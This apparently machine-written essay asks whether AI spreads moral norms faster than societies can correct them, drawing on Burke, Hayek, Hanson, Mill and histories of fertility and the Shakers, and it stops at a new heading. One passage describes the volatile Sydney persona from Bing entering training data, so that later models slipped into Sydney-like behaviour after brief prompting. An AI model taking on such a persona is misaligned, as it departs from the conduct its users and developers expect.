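# Does AI change moral norms faster than society can correct its mistakes?

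## What does the argument claim, and what counts as a moral mistake?

A moral norm is a shared rule about right and wrong conduct that people expect one another to follow. Some changes in norms turn out badly. A tradition that includes the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke and the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek holds that societies find out which norms are bad mostly by living under them, slowly and in many places at once. Some researchers in cultural evolution, which studies how ideas and customs spread, compete and die out, hold a similar view. If they are right, artificial intelligence may be a problem, because AI systems that spread new norms to nearly everyone within a few years would remove both the time and the differences between places that this process depends on.

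The small family is a useful case because researchers know roughly when it arrived in different places. The modern ideal that a couple should marry, have a few children and then stop started in France. *Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) follows its spread across Europe from 1830 to 1970. Barcelona began its shift to small families in 1865, sixty years before Bilbao, another Spanish city with almost the same literacy rate. Spolaore and Wacziarg attribute the gap largely to language and the culture that goes with it, because Catalan is fairly close to French and Basque is unrelated. The same pattern appears in Belgium, where the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe paired 70 French-speaking villages with Dutch-speaking neighbours in similar economic circumstances. In 62 of the pairs, births fell first on the French-speaking side, and the average lead was twenty years.

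So for decades two Spanish cities lived by very different rules about family size. An index of births within marriage averaged 0.46 in Barcelona and 0.71 in Bilbao between 1881 and 1910. A doctor in Bilbao who wondered how small families affected mothers' health, or old people with fewer children to support them, could go to Barcelona to find out. People did use foreign experience in this way. Spolaore recounts in *Modern Fertility*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, that when Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh stood trial in England in 1877 over a cheap book about birth control, they cited French teaching and practice in their defence.

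If the small-family norm had reached Barcelona, Bilbao and every village in Flanders within two years, Besant and Bradlaugh could not have cited France as a country that had adopted it a generation earlier. Someone who thought small families were a disaster would have had just as little evidence. The example concerns how people could have found out whether the norm was good, and takes no position on whether it was.

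### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot reliably tell in advance which new moral norms are mistaken.
2. Mistakes show in their consequences, when different communities try different norms over time.
3. AI spreads norms faster and more uniformly than earlier means did.
4. The detection and reversal of mistakes do not speed up as much.

Therefore more people live under mistaken norms before anyone corrects them.

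The word "reliably" limits premise 1 to norms whose effects depend on many people's later choices. People who propose or oppose such a norm are mostly guessing what it will do. The premise doesn't cover a norm of poisoning wells, which people can reject without an experiment.

Several terms help explain premise 2. An error signal is evidence that a norm is doing harm, such as a rising death rate, testimony from people who suffered under it, or people leaving. Feedback latency is the time between when a community adopts the norm and when that signal appears. Variation means that different communities live by different norms at the same time. It provides comparison groups, which are people who have not adopted the norm and whose outcomes show what it changed. Bilbao was Barcelona's comparison group until 1925, though an imperfect one because the cities also differed in other ways.

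Selection is the process by which people keep and copy some norms while others die out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence step by step, describes two ways this happens. Some customs, such as a useful recipe or a way of settling disputes, spread because they benefit people. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion, but even these have needed living human communities to carry them, and a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to its rivals. This limits the damage a custom can do, though the limit is quite high. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "cultural drift" for changes in norms that selection does not keep in check.

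The conclusion depends on how long a norm's harm takes to show relative to how long the norm takes to spread. Suppose the harm takes twenty years to show. If the norm spreads evenly across towns over sixty years, a third of them have it by then and the rest can still decline. If it spreads in two years, every town has it by then, and most have had it for about nineteen years. To keep the share at a third, the harm would have to show within eight months. Showing that AI speeds up detection as much as it speeds up spread would therefore answer a large part of the argument, however fast norms move.

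Speed is a large part of the argument but not all of it, because speed and uniformity hinder the correction of moral mistakes in different ways. If a norm spread through half the towns in two years and never reached the others, people would have less time to reflect, but the other towns would remain as a comparison group. If it spread through all the towns at the same even pace over sixty years, people would have more time to reflect but no comparison group. Premise 3 requires that AI both accelerates moral change and makes moral views more alike, and evidence of the first is not evidence of the second.

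Premise 4 also has two parts, noticing a mistake and undoing it. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) explains that norms are "sticky" because people punish those who break them and feel guilty when they break them themselves. Stickiness can delay a society's response when circumstances change quickly, but it can also keep a society steady through a passing shock. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a norm's prevalence is typically a key driver of its further spread, and that some norms last for very long periods even when they are maladaptive. The extreme case is lock-in, in which a set of values or beliefs is dominant and hard to change, even by contrary evidence. Together, these observations make it plausible that a norm could spread quickly but be slow to undo. Neither paper measures whether AI widens the gap between those two speeds.

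*Gradual Disempowerment* comes close to stating the whole argument. It says that societies have built up resistance to dangerous ideas through experience, and that faster cultural change "could overwhelm these natural correction mechanisms". The paper has no measurements to support this forecast. It also discusses at length a different danger, that AI systems become carriers of culture themselves, so that a harmful idea no longer needs a healthy human community to sustain it. One example is Sydney, the volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and a persona is not a moral norm, but unlike recipes and religions, this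 pattern spread partly through machines.

### How a technology changes what people think is right

Premise 3 assumes that a technology can change moral norms. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) sort the ways this happens into six mechanisms across three domains. They discuss changes in what people believe and do, and don't address whether moral truth itself ever changes.

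| Domain | What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Adds options, or sometimes removes them | Ventilators could sustain a body after the brain had stopped working, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to a new definition of death |
| Decisions | Changes what a choice costs | Contraception cut the risk of pregnancy, and the taboo on sex before marriage weakened |
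| Relationships | Makes new relationships possible | The internet connects people with distant strangers; robots and AI may become partners of a new kind |
| Relationships | Changes what people expect of each other | Email and smartphones created a duty to reply promptly, and then demands for a right to switch off |
| Relationships | Shifts the balance of power | Cameras help states watch citizens and help citizens record the police |
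| Perception | Supplies new information and mental models | Ultrasound presents the foetus as a possible patient |

The contraception example bears directly on premise 1. By the estimates that Danaher and Sætra cite, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from upwards of 85 percent to below 5 percent, so it is easy to understand why attitudes to sex outside marriage changed. According to the economist Marina Adshade, contraception also ended up making unmarried parenthood more acceptable, which no one would have inferred from its effect on pregnancy alone. Some of the people who took up the new norm went without contraception, or it failed them, and they had children outside marriage. As more did so, the stigma on such births weakened too.

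Danaher and Sætra also suggest that technology may tend to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice while increasing the later ones. People saw the car's advantages at once but took much longer to recognize its damage to air and climate. Danaher and Sætra offer this as a hypothesis worth exploring, and a couple of examples cannot establish a tendency. If it holds generally, norms around a new technology would form before people could see its later drawbacks.

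Danaher and Sætra do not claim that their taxonomy is complete. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to it, adds that moral concepts shape how a technology affects morals. Its example is "brain death", a concept whose moral implications developed through interaction with new medical technology. Danaher and Sætra also insist that ideologies, institutions and material conditions matter as well as technology. The European fertility figures support this view. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that education, lower infant mortality and city life were all associated with smaller families, but that changed incentives were not enough to reduce family size until the norm changed too.

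Research on broadcasting had already shown that a medium can help such a norm spread. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied Brazil, where the television network Globo produced most of the popular soap operas, and the families in them were small. Globo entered local markets at different times, so they could compare areas that received the programmes with areas that did not yet. Women in the covered areas had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which fits women deciding to stop having children rather than to start later. If Globo had reached the whole country at once, this comparison would have been impossible.

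An AI chatbot can work through several of Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms together. It is a new kind of conversation partner, it makes advice easier to get, and it supplies the information and wording through which a person comes to see a problem. Unlike a ventilator or a contraceptive pill, it can also express a moral opinion. A model's moral default is the stance it takes when the user has not asked for another. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September, roughly one person in seven. No soap opera or French pamphlet on family size gave a single company an audience that large, though many of these users are no doubt writing code or checking recipes, and a person who reads an opinion need not adopt it.

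### Three standards for a mistake

The argument needs a definition of "mistaken", which this report has not yet given. A norm might count as mistaken because it harms people, whether or not they complain. It might count as mistaken because those who lived under it reject it once they are in a position to judge. Or it might count as mistaken because it causes the society that holds it to shrink and lose out to others.

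A norm can be a mistake by the standard of survival without clearly being one by the standard of harm. The Shakers, a Christian sect that began in England around 1747 and organised itself in the United States in the 1780s, required celibacy of all members. At their peak, in the first half of the nineteenth century, they had about 4,000 to 6,000 members. In 2026 they had two. Requiring celibacy of everyone was clearly a mistake if the standard is survival, but it is much harder to call it one on grounds of harm, at least where adults chose the life freely. That life also included pacifism and an equality between the sexes that was rare at the time.

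Treating people's rejection of a norm as the sign of a moral mistake can give conflicting results, even for two sisters raised in the same community. In 1907 Ethel Hudson, aged eleven, and her older sister Elizabeth left a broken home in Massachusetts, and the Shakers of Canterbury, New Hampshire, took them in. Elizabeth left at twenty, but Ethel stayed until her death in 1992, the last Shaker in the village.

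Each standard changes the argument about AI somewhat. If the standard is survival, how uniformly a norm is adopted matters much more than how fast it spreads. The Shakers' decline took well over a century, and with a delay that long, a norm will have reached everyone before the signal is clear, whether it spreads in sixty years or in two. Shaker celibacy was harmless to the human species because nearly everyone else went on having children. If the whole world had adopted it, nobody would have been left to learn from the mistake. Premise 1 looks weak in this example, because anyone could have worked out in 1790 that a community without births depends on recruits. Survival is also a poor guide to whether a norm is good. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws a comparison with natural selection, which favours reproduction rather than the welfare of animals, and points out that ideologies have often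 been good at preserving themselves and bad for the people who held them.

If harm is the standard, speed matters a great deal. Many harms show within years or a few decades, so a norm that spreads in two years outpaces correction, while one that takes sixty years may not. Premise 4 is also most open to attack under this standard, because statistics can reveal a harm long before any society collapses, and people can get better at collecting and reading statistics. But it is hard to agree on what to count as harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that what people want and value is largely a product of their culture, and many earlier societies would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A norm that spreads everywhere may therefore change what people count as harm as well as how they behave.

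Rejection has a different weakness, because it depends on people who know of an alternative and have somewhere to go. Elizabeth Hudson could leave the village for a country full of people who were not Shakers. Where a norm holds everywhere, hardly anyone leaves, whether the norm is good or bad, and an observer could easily mistake this for contentment. The observer would then have to rely mostly on complaints and testimony from people who had never lived any other way.

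## Why would slow, decentralized trial catch moral mistakes?

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that people discover bad arrangements by living under them. The French National Assembly was then redesigning the country from first principles. Burke thought designing a state was an experimental science, and a slow one, because "the real effects of moral causes are not always immediate". A measure may do harm at first and turn out well, or begin pleasantly and end in disgrace. Judging which measures are good takes more experience than one person can gain in a lifetime. So Burke wanted reformers to change a little at a time, watch what each step did, and use the result to choose the next.

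Burke also saw the value of comparing societies. He approved of the ancient Romans for sending commissioners to study the best republics within reach before rewriting their own laws. He did not oppose all change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* quotes his remark that a state without the means of some change lacks the means of conserving itself.

Burke is weaker on what would count as finding a mistake. He writes that English thinkers look for the "latent wisdom" in inherited prejudices and seldom fail to find it. A search that nearly always finds wisdom is a poor way to detect mistaken prejudices. Burke also believed that no discoveries remained to be made in morality. He saw slow reform as a way to fit institutions to moral truths that people already knew, so using it to find out whether a moral norm is itself mistaken goes beyond his argument.

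### Two reasons for caution

Burns (2020), in *Conservatism*, separates two arguments that go back to Burke. The sceptical argument is that nobody can foresee what a large social change will do. The traditionalist argument is that old practices contain knowledge, much of which the people who follow them could not put into words. Scepticism supports premise 1 of the argument about AI, that people cannot reliably tell in advance which new norms are mistaken. Traditionalism is closer to premise 2, since it assumes that experience has already eliminated many bad practices. A person can accept either argument without the other, so there would still be a case for caution even if tradition held no special wisdom.

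The computer scientist and political writer Kieron O'Hara defends a modern version of the sceptical argument in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value* (2016). He starts from the "knowledge principle" that societies are so complex, and change so constantly along with their members, that data and theories about them are highly uncertain. He recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't favour caution, because an unforeseen effect could equally be good. He therefore adds a "change principle", which places the burden of proof on the innovator because people typically undervalue the present state of society, and an innovation always risks destroying something that works and may not achieve its aim. Ideally, change should be incremental, reversible where possible, and rigorously evaluated before the next step.

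O'Hara's argument relies heavily on the claim that people undervalue what they have. His reason is that someone devoted to a single goal, such as equality, notices mainly where society falls short of it and overlooks what else society does well. This is plausible for committed ideologues but less so for comfortable people, who have good reason to overvalue the way things are. O'Hara does allow for less caution when the status quo is worse, since an innovator in Syria in 2016 had much less to lose than one in Luxembourg. But conditions within one country can be good for most people and terrible for a few, and his two principles leave open whose situation should decide how careful to be.

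The twentieth-century British philosopher Michael Oakeshott gave a reason why even a well-informed reformer knows too little. *Rationalism in Politics* (Oakeshott, 1947) divides knowledge into technical knowledge, which can be written down as rules, and practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains the technique of cooking, but a good cook learns the rest by working beside someone who already knows it. Oakeshott extended this to morals in his 1948 essay "The Tower of Babel". Custom, he wrote, changes all the time and varies from place to place, but no single change is great or sudden. He trusted the deliberate pursuit of moral ideals much less than custom. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes*, quotes his warning that "every moral ideal is potentially an obsession", as when people are so eager for justice that they forget charity.

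If Oakeshott is right, the first people to sense that a new norm is going wrong may be unable to explain why, and anyone who listens only to stated arguments will miss their warning. But unease that people cannot explain may also be prejudice. Comparing how people fare under different norms would help show which it is, and that is a reason to keep some places where people live differently.

Oakeshott thought confident reformers had little patience for such places. If reason has found the best solution to a problem, then letting part of society escape it means tolerating irrationality. On this view, Bilbao's slowness to adopt the small family would be a defect to remove, though it also made Bilbao useful to anyone studying Barcelona. But Oakeshott's own list of rationalist projects includes a world state, the revival of Gaelic as an official language, and votes for women. Very few people who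 have lived with votes for women want to give them up, so we can't predict much about how a reform will turn out from its having begun as an abstract principle.

### Trial without a planner

Burke's reformer takes a step, looks at the result and takes another. Moral norms usually have no such reformer, because no legislature sets the rules about when to marry or whom to shun. Friedrich Hayek's theory, as Burns summarises it, doesn't need one. Practices go through a "winnowing and sifting" as groups that happened to adopt useful ones gain an advantage over groups that did not. People pass the practices on by imitation, without needing to know why they work. The process has four steps, and each can fail.

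Slow, decentralized trial can expose a harmful norm only if communities differ in that norm while resembling each other in most other ways. Otherwise, nobody can tell which difference did the damage. Communities must also choose somewhat independently, since a hundred villages that all copied the same preacher amount to roughly one trial. Hayek recognized the importance of this variation. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he granted that a nation might destroy itself by its moral beliefs, and that only the eventual results could show which beliefs were destructive. He thought the danger was small in a free society, because groups with impractical ideals would decline and others would replace them. But he said this happens only where "such ideals are not enforced on all" (quoted in Denis, 2002, *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*).

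The norm must then affect the people who hold it while some communities still live differently. Nobody needs to understand these effects, since a group whose rules leave it hungry will shrink whether or not its members work out why. Norms that mainly hurt outsiders escape this check. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that hostility to strangers could persist because it helped the groups that practised it.

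In the third step, imitation or exit, people see how others are doing and copy them or join them. This requires information and the freedom to act on it, and even then people make mistakes, because they rarely know which of a neighbour's habits explains her success. One shortcut is to copy whoever has prestige. Burns takes an example from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution. On the Pacific island of Pohnpei, men gain prestige by bringing enormous yams to certain feasts, so ambitious men put great effort into growing them, although this is an inefficient way to produce food.

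Another shortcut is to copy the majority. In Boyd and Richerson's standard model of conformity, if a share *p* of people hold a norm now, the share in the next generation is

*p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)*

where *D*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards the majority. With *D* at 0.5, a norm that 60 percent of people hold rises to 62.4 percent, and one that 40 percent hold falls to 37.6 percent. The formula has no term for what the norm does to anyone. Conformity therefore protects a bad norm as well as a good one once most people have adopted it, and correction needs some other force strong enough to overcome it.

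The last step is retention. A community has to keep what it has learned after the people who remember the reason have died, usually by raising children to follow it. Burke valued prejudice for this purpose because it lets people act in an emergency without hesitating. But what a community retains can become harmful when circumstances change. Buchanan and Powell suggest that a readiness to follow forceful leaders helped prehistoric groups coordinate but is dangerous when modern states are threatening each other with war. When these steps weaken while norms keep changing, the result is what Hanson calls cultural drift.

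### Does the group with the better norm win?

Hayek's critics pointed out that this account doesn't explain why anyone would keep following a rule that helps the group but harms the person who follows it. Viktor Vanberg and David Ramsay Steele attacked his theory of group selection in the 1980s. Vanberg's objection, which Denis takes from the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, was that Hayek treated a rule's usefulness to the system as enough to explain why the rule exists, and never described the process that keeps it going. Denis adds that in a population of altruists, one selfish person does better than his neighbours, who notice and copy him until the altruism disappears. Denis concludes that group selection fails in human societies for the same reasons that it fails in biology.

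An invented example shows the limits of this objection. Suppose two villages have 100 people each. In the first, 90 people share food in hard times; in the second, 10 do. Each person has one child on average, plus a bonus equal to the fraction of sharers in the village, minus 0.2 for anyone who shares, and children copy their parents. Sharers in the first village then average 1.7 children and non-sharers 1.9. In the second village the figures are 0.9 and 1.1. After one generation the proportion of sharers has fallen in both villages, from 90 to 89 percent and from 10 to about 8 percent. But across both villages it has risen from 50 to 58 percent, because the sharing village grew so much faster. Denis is still right about the long run. If nothing else changes, non-sharers keep gaining inside each village until sharing dies out.

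Suppose that villagers in the first village punish non-sharers, who then have 0.3 fewer children on average (and ignore any effect on the punishers). Non-sharers there now average 1.6 children against the sharers' 1.7, so the rebel no longer has an advantage. People do punish those who break norms, so Denis's "identical reasons" is too strong. But punishment can sustain any norm, as Boyd and Richerson noted in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A village can enforce foot-binding as firmly as food sharing. Both norms are stable within the village, so the pressure to drop the bad one has to come largely from contact or competition with places that have a different norm. Punishment therefore repairs part of Hayek's theory but makes it even more dependent on variation.

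Scholars also disagree about whether Hayek believed that whatever survives is good. The economist Douglas Glen Whitman defended him in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* (1998), whose title refers to the Voltaire character who insists that all is for the best. Whitman cites, among other evidence, a passage where Hayek denies that surviving traditions are necessarily good, any more than cockroaches are. Denis replies that in the next sentence Hayek claims that civilisation depends on certain traditions, and that discarding them would doom much of humanity to poverty and death. Denis also observes that when Hayek admits bad outcomes, he tends to blame state interference.

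Whitman seems right about the cockroaches. Someone can believe that particular traditions keep millions of people alive without believing that survival makes a tradition right. But Denis has identified the question that matters for policy, which is whether the process that produces norms generally benefits people. If it does, patience with a harmful norm makes sense because the process is unfinished, but if it has no tendency to benefit people, waiting may achieve nothing. Hayek, the leading theorist of decentralised trial, conceded in 1973 that law which grows up spontaneously can reach an impasse that it cannot escape on its own, or will not correct quickly enough, and that legislation may then be the only way out.

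### Does survival show that a norm is right?

Burns tries to connect the survival of norms with their rightness. He starts from reliabilism, a theory on which a belief counts as knowledge if it is true, comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, and is not true merely by luck. A visitor to a zoo can know that the animal in front of her is a zebra without being able to explain how eyesight works. Burns's "Social Knowledge Argument" applies this theory to deference to tradition. He argues that cultural evolution tends to keep practices that help a group's members survive and reproduce, which they can do only if many of their needs are met, including those for food, company and cooperation. Actions that meet human needs are ordinarily right. In some societies, then, most traditions will be sound, and people who simply defer to them will mostly hold true moral beliefs. Burns sets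 no exact threshold for reliability, but he thinks a process that is right 80 percent of the time would very plausibly count as reliable.

Buchanan and Powell's counterexamples are the Indian caste system, duelling, foot-binding and female genital mutilation. Burns agrees that all four are bad, but he answers that they show only that cultural evolution can produce bad traditions, not that it usually does. He adds that critics overcount bad traditions when they assume one right answer for every society. Among the Na of south-western China, a man visits his partner at night and returns before sunrise to the household he grew up in, and children grow up with their mother's family. Burns thinks both this arrangement and the Western nuclear family can provide dependable child-rearing.

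Burns's reply to Buchanan and Powell is fair within its limits, but his argument still has serious problems. He accepts that only evidence could show whether most of a society's traditions are sound, and it isn't obvious how anyone would count them. Caste, for example, could count as one tradition or several thousand. A simple count would also give a rule of etiquette the same weight as slavery. Ninety percent of a society's traditions could be sound while the rest ruined the lives of a fifth of its people.

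A group can also prosper without meeting the needs of all its members. A caste society depended on the labour of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the hierarchy, but did not need them to have self-respect. Selection between groups catches a harm only to the extent that the harm weakens the group. Denis makes a related point that individuals rise within a nation by following rules that help them gain power, whether or not those rules are good for the nation. So a group's success is a reasonable guide to whether its norms are mistaken if the standard is survival, a rough guide if the standard is harm, and very little guide if the standard is rejection by those who live under the norms.

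Even if Burns is right, his argument supports only norms that have already been through slow, decentralized trial. A norm that most of the world adopted last year hasn't had that trial, whether it came from a philosopher or a chatbot.

### Hearing from the people a norm harms

Foot-binding shows how a norm can suppress the evidence that it is a mistake. According to Buchanan and Powell, as Burns reports, the practice began among elites and spread, and the first women to refuse it badly damaged their chances of marriage in societies where unmarried women had bleak economic prospects. A mother could therefore bind her daughter's feet even if she hated the practice.

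In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave room for "different experiments of living", so long as they did not injure others. He agreed that it would be absurd to live as though earlier generations had learned nothing. But their experience might have been too narrow, or they might have misread it, and a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. People who try a way of life can report how it went, so others can learn from it without a group having to die out first.

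In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's upbringing as one of these experiments. Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory of happiness. At twenty Mill fell into a depression that the theory did not help him understand, and he recovered partly by reading Wordsworth. He later revised his view of what makes a life good. One life is a tiny sample, and depression has many causes, but the evidence came from Mill himself and within years.

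Anderson's later lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) applies the idea to Britain's abolition of slavery. She argues that power biases the moral judgement of those who hold it, so slaveholders were among the people least likely to notice their mistake by thinking about it. It took petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people to make Britain confront the issue. Emancipation in the 1830s then tested both sides' predictions. Defenders of slavery had warned of bloodshed and idleness, but the bloodshed did not come. Many abolitionists had promised that free workers would produce more sugar than slaves, yet in Jamaica output fell steeply, partly because freed people left the estates to farm for themselves. Emancipation looked like a failure if judged by sugar output, but the choices freed people made, which slavery had denied them, suggested that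 it was a success.

Slavery had lasted for centuries despite plenty of local variation. Britain then freed around 800,000 people within a few years, a much faster change than the kind Burke recommended. People could still learn from the result because other countries had not yet followed. In 1837 two American abolitionists, James Thome and Horace Kimball, spent six months in Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica studying how emancipation was working. They published a favourable report for American readers, whose country still had slavery. They were far from neutral, but sceptical readers could travel to Antigua and check their claims.

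## Had this process weakened before AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the process Hayek described broke down long before chatbots existed. His index, *My Culture Posts*, lists about fifty pieces on culture up to early 2025. He makes the case most fully in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a long conversation with the podcaster Ivan.

Hanson accepts that technology is improving faster than ever. One workshop can try a new tool, and its neighbours can copy it if it works. But someone who thinks her society is wrong about marriage can't test an alternative alone, because other people will punish her or the law will stop her. Hanson's example is organ donation (he evidently means paid donation), which he says only Iran allows. Norms like these differ much more between groups than within them, so only a whole group can test one.

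Hanson takes the idea from biology. Members of a species must share certain basic features to breed with each other, so those features change mainly as some species flourish and others die out. Rivers, reefs and rainforests divide life into many small species, and Hanson says more of today's life descends from such places than from large open habitats. He sees the same pattern in business, where industries with many small firms innovate more overall than industries with a few large ones. When Ivan asked how big the biological effect was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers.

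Ivan also pointed out that cultures have less clear boundaries than species do. The finance departments of two companies may have more in common than finance and engineering in the same company. Hanson answers by taking one norm at a time and asking whether the group that insists on conformity to it is a family, a firm, a nation or the whole world. This works better than the species analogy because it doesn't require deciding where one culture ends and the next begins. Specialists also support part of the premise. Richerson and his colleagues present quantitative evidence that human groups compete and that their success depends on cultural differences. This is evidence that selection between groups has worked, but it doesn't show whether it still does.

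### Four changes since 1700

Hanson pictures each culture as a point on a map with one habitable region. Points inside the region multiply, and points outside it die off. The region moves as circumstances change, and the points move too. Humanity does well as long as some points stay inside the region. That depends on four things, all of which Hanson thinks have got worse.

| | Around 1700 | Now |
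|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | One or two hundred national cultures, with a single elite culture across them |
| Selection | War, famine and disease could finish off a community with bad norms | Cultures are rich, healthy and at peace, and hardly ever die |
| Change in circumstances | The world economy doubled about every thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty |
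| Change in the norms themselves | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements change norms on purpose |

An invented example shows why the first row matters. Suppose each culture has a 90 percent chance of going badly wrong over some period. The chance that they all do is 90 percent if there is only one culture, about 35 percent if there are ten independent cultures, and less than 1 in 30,000 if there are a hundred independent cultures.

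Hanson's starting figure of hundreds of thousands of cultures looks too high, though, if it is meant to count independent ones. The world had roughly 600 million people in 1700, so his figure is close to the number of villages, and villages from Portugal to Poland took their rules on marriage from the same Church. Hanson briefly mentions Christianity as a possible exception, but for moral norms it is a very large one. His claim about the present rests heavily on his impression that ambitious people everywhere now behave alike. Ivan asked whether anyone could measure global variety, and Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each kind of difference. He would accept a count of ten cultures today instead of one, which he still considers a vast reduction. He is probably right that the number has fallen, but nobody has measured by how much.

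Deliberate change, in the last row, could in principle help a society keep up, but Hanson objects to how people choose what to change. Around 1900, he says, cultural elites began to admire innovation in art, politics and manners. High schools and colleges then brought young people together, and the young formed their own movements. In surveys he has run, the young win at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old. He thinks these movements choose changes based on almost anything except whether a change will help their society last.

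### Why he reads falling fertility as a symptom

Hanson reached this view by thinking about birth rates. He thinks several modern norms together lower them, such as giving each child a great deal of parental attention and having children later in life. He asked why so many norms would move in the same direction, and concluded that whatever used to weed out such norms had stopped working. If he is right, raising the birth rate would treat one symptom without preventing other norms from going wrong.

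Norms that drift at random should raise births about as often as they lower them. If nearly all of them lower births, that also counts against Hanson's account, and a shared cause such as longer schooling or cheap contraception looks more likely. Weak selection might explain why nothing has reversed the trend, but it doesn't explain the trend itself. Hanson regards "drift" as a provisional name. The dates don't fit his account well either. Small families were already spreading across Europe from 1830, while Hanson places the merging of French peasant communities into one nation in the late nineteenth century. Europe still had a lot of local variety when the norm spread, and most towns where people could see families shrinking in neighbouring towns eventually adopted it too.

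Hanson expects something like the fall of Rome. He predicts that population will peak and decline, the economy will shrink, and innovation will nearly stop. He expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish or the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to eventually become the majority. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. At that rate there would be 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson admits the projection is naive, but he thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

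Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, finds the predicted collapse of innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument. It notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson also doubt the prediction, because universities and laboratories have made discovery less dependent on the number of people. Whether societies can still correct their moral mistakes does not depend on this forecast.

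### Is drift bad, and is it real?

Hanson calls a norm maladaptive if it makes the culture holding it less likely to last. He does not claim that an adaptive norm is morally right. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view drift is then a problem, since selection has worked if the Amish replace liberal societies. Hanson replied in the comments that people who value their culture should want to prevent its replacement, just as Romans who liked Roman life had reason to resist the Christian culture that succeeded it.

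Hanson's reply is coherent, but it turns a theory about humanity into a plea for particular values, and selection may not favour those values. He most wants to save open inquiry, and he lists democracy and gender equality among the other things at risk. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that the wish to protect cherished norms from selection may itself help make the culture maladaptive. Hanson advises choosing the few things one cares about most and combining them with habits that help a community survive.

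Several of Hanson's readers object that a norm can disappear without its holders dying. Because ideas spread from person to person, they argue, a country can drop a bad norm and carry on, as Britain did with slavery. Hanson would agree that people often drop norms, which is part of his complaint, but he and these readers disagree about whether people drop the harmful ones. Testimony and statistics are of little help in identifying a harmful norm when its main effect is on how many great-grandchildren a community has.

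Other readers think variety fell because the losing cultures were worse. Millions of people migrate to rich, liberal societies and few go the other way, and if better cultures replace worse ones, fewer should remain. This must be true of some vanished customs. But governments also destroyed cultures by force. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a scholar of Catalan on French families in which grandparents and grandchildren have different languages, and the young are ashamed of their grandparents' language. A village that lost its way of life because of pressure from state schools did not lose it because its marriage customs had failed. Even a culture that was better than its rivals in 1900 may need alternatives to learn from when conditions change.

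Variety may also be coming back, since people on different social media sites now seem to differ more than people in different English-speaking countries. Hanson calls most such differences shallow, because people may disagree passionately about *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* while marrying, working and raising children in much the same way. Unconventional groups he has known changed their enthusiasms every decade or so, and their children went to college and mixed with everyone else. The Amish have stayed different by limiting contact with outsiders, which is one reason they refuse cars. An online group could still be a useful comparison for norms its members can practise under the same laws as everyone else, such as how to divide housework, but not for the effects of a different marriage law.

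Few people seem to want deeper variety. In *Moral Compromise*, Hanson describes speaking about drift to 75 bright teenagers. Their most common objection by far was that they did not want to question their inherited morals, and many were horrified at the idea of encouraging cultures with different ones.

### Would AI stop the drift?

Hanson has become more hopeful about AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post from July 2024, he considered human-level AI systems and emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Their owners could copy them so cheaply that wages would fall to subsistence level, and selection would become harsh again. Variety could fall, because easy communication would draw digital minds towards a single culture, or rise, because different groups might handle the change from human workers differently. He saw no reason why such minds would drift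 less than people do, since they would take their norms from people. He also saw tight human control as a drawback, because AI systems that had to keep human values would drift along with humans.

Hanson is more optimistic in a later post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. Most people hate the idea of markets running families or governments, but they seem fairly relaxed about markets running AI, and Hanson thinks competition among AI systems could be strong enough to end drift. This would fail if people loved AI systems enough to shield them from competition, or feared them enough to force human culture on them.

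A reader replied that Hanson was using "adaptive" in several senses. An AI system succeeds in a market if it makes money for its owner, who then runs more copies. That is different from helping a human community last, and another reader thought the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. Competition may not preserve variety either. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues that competitors come to pursue proxies, simple indicators that stand in for what they really want, and that this gradually removes the variation on which long-term adaptation depends. Tan's article is a perspective piece, so it offers a reason to doubt Hanson's hope more than a test of it. Hanson is also discussing AI systems with cultures of their own, not chatbots that change what their users think is right.

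### Deliberate steering

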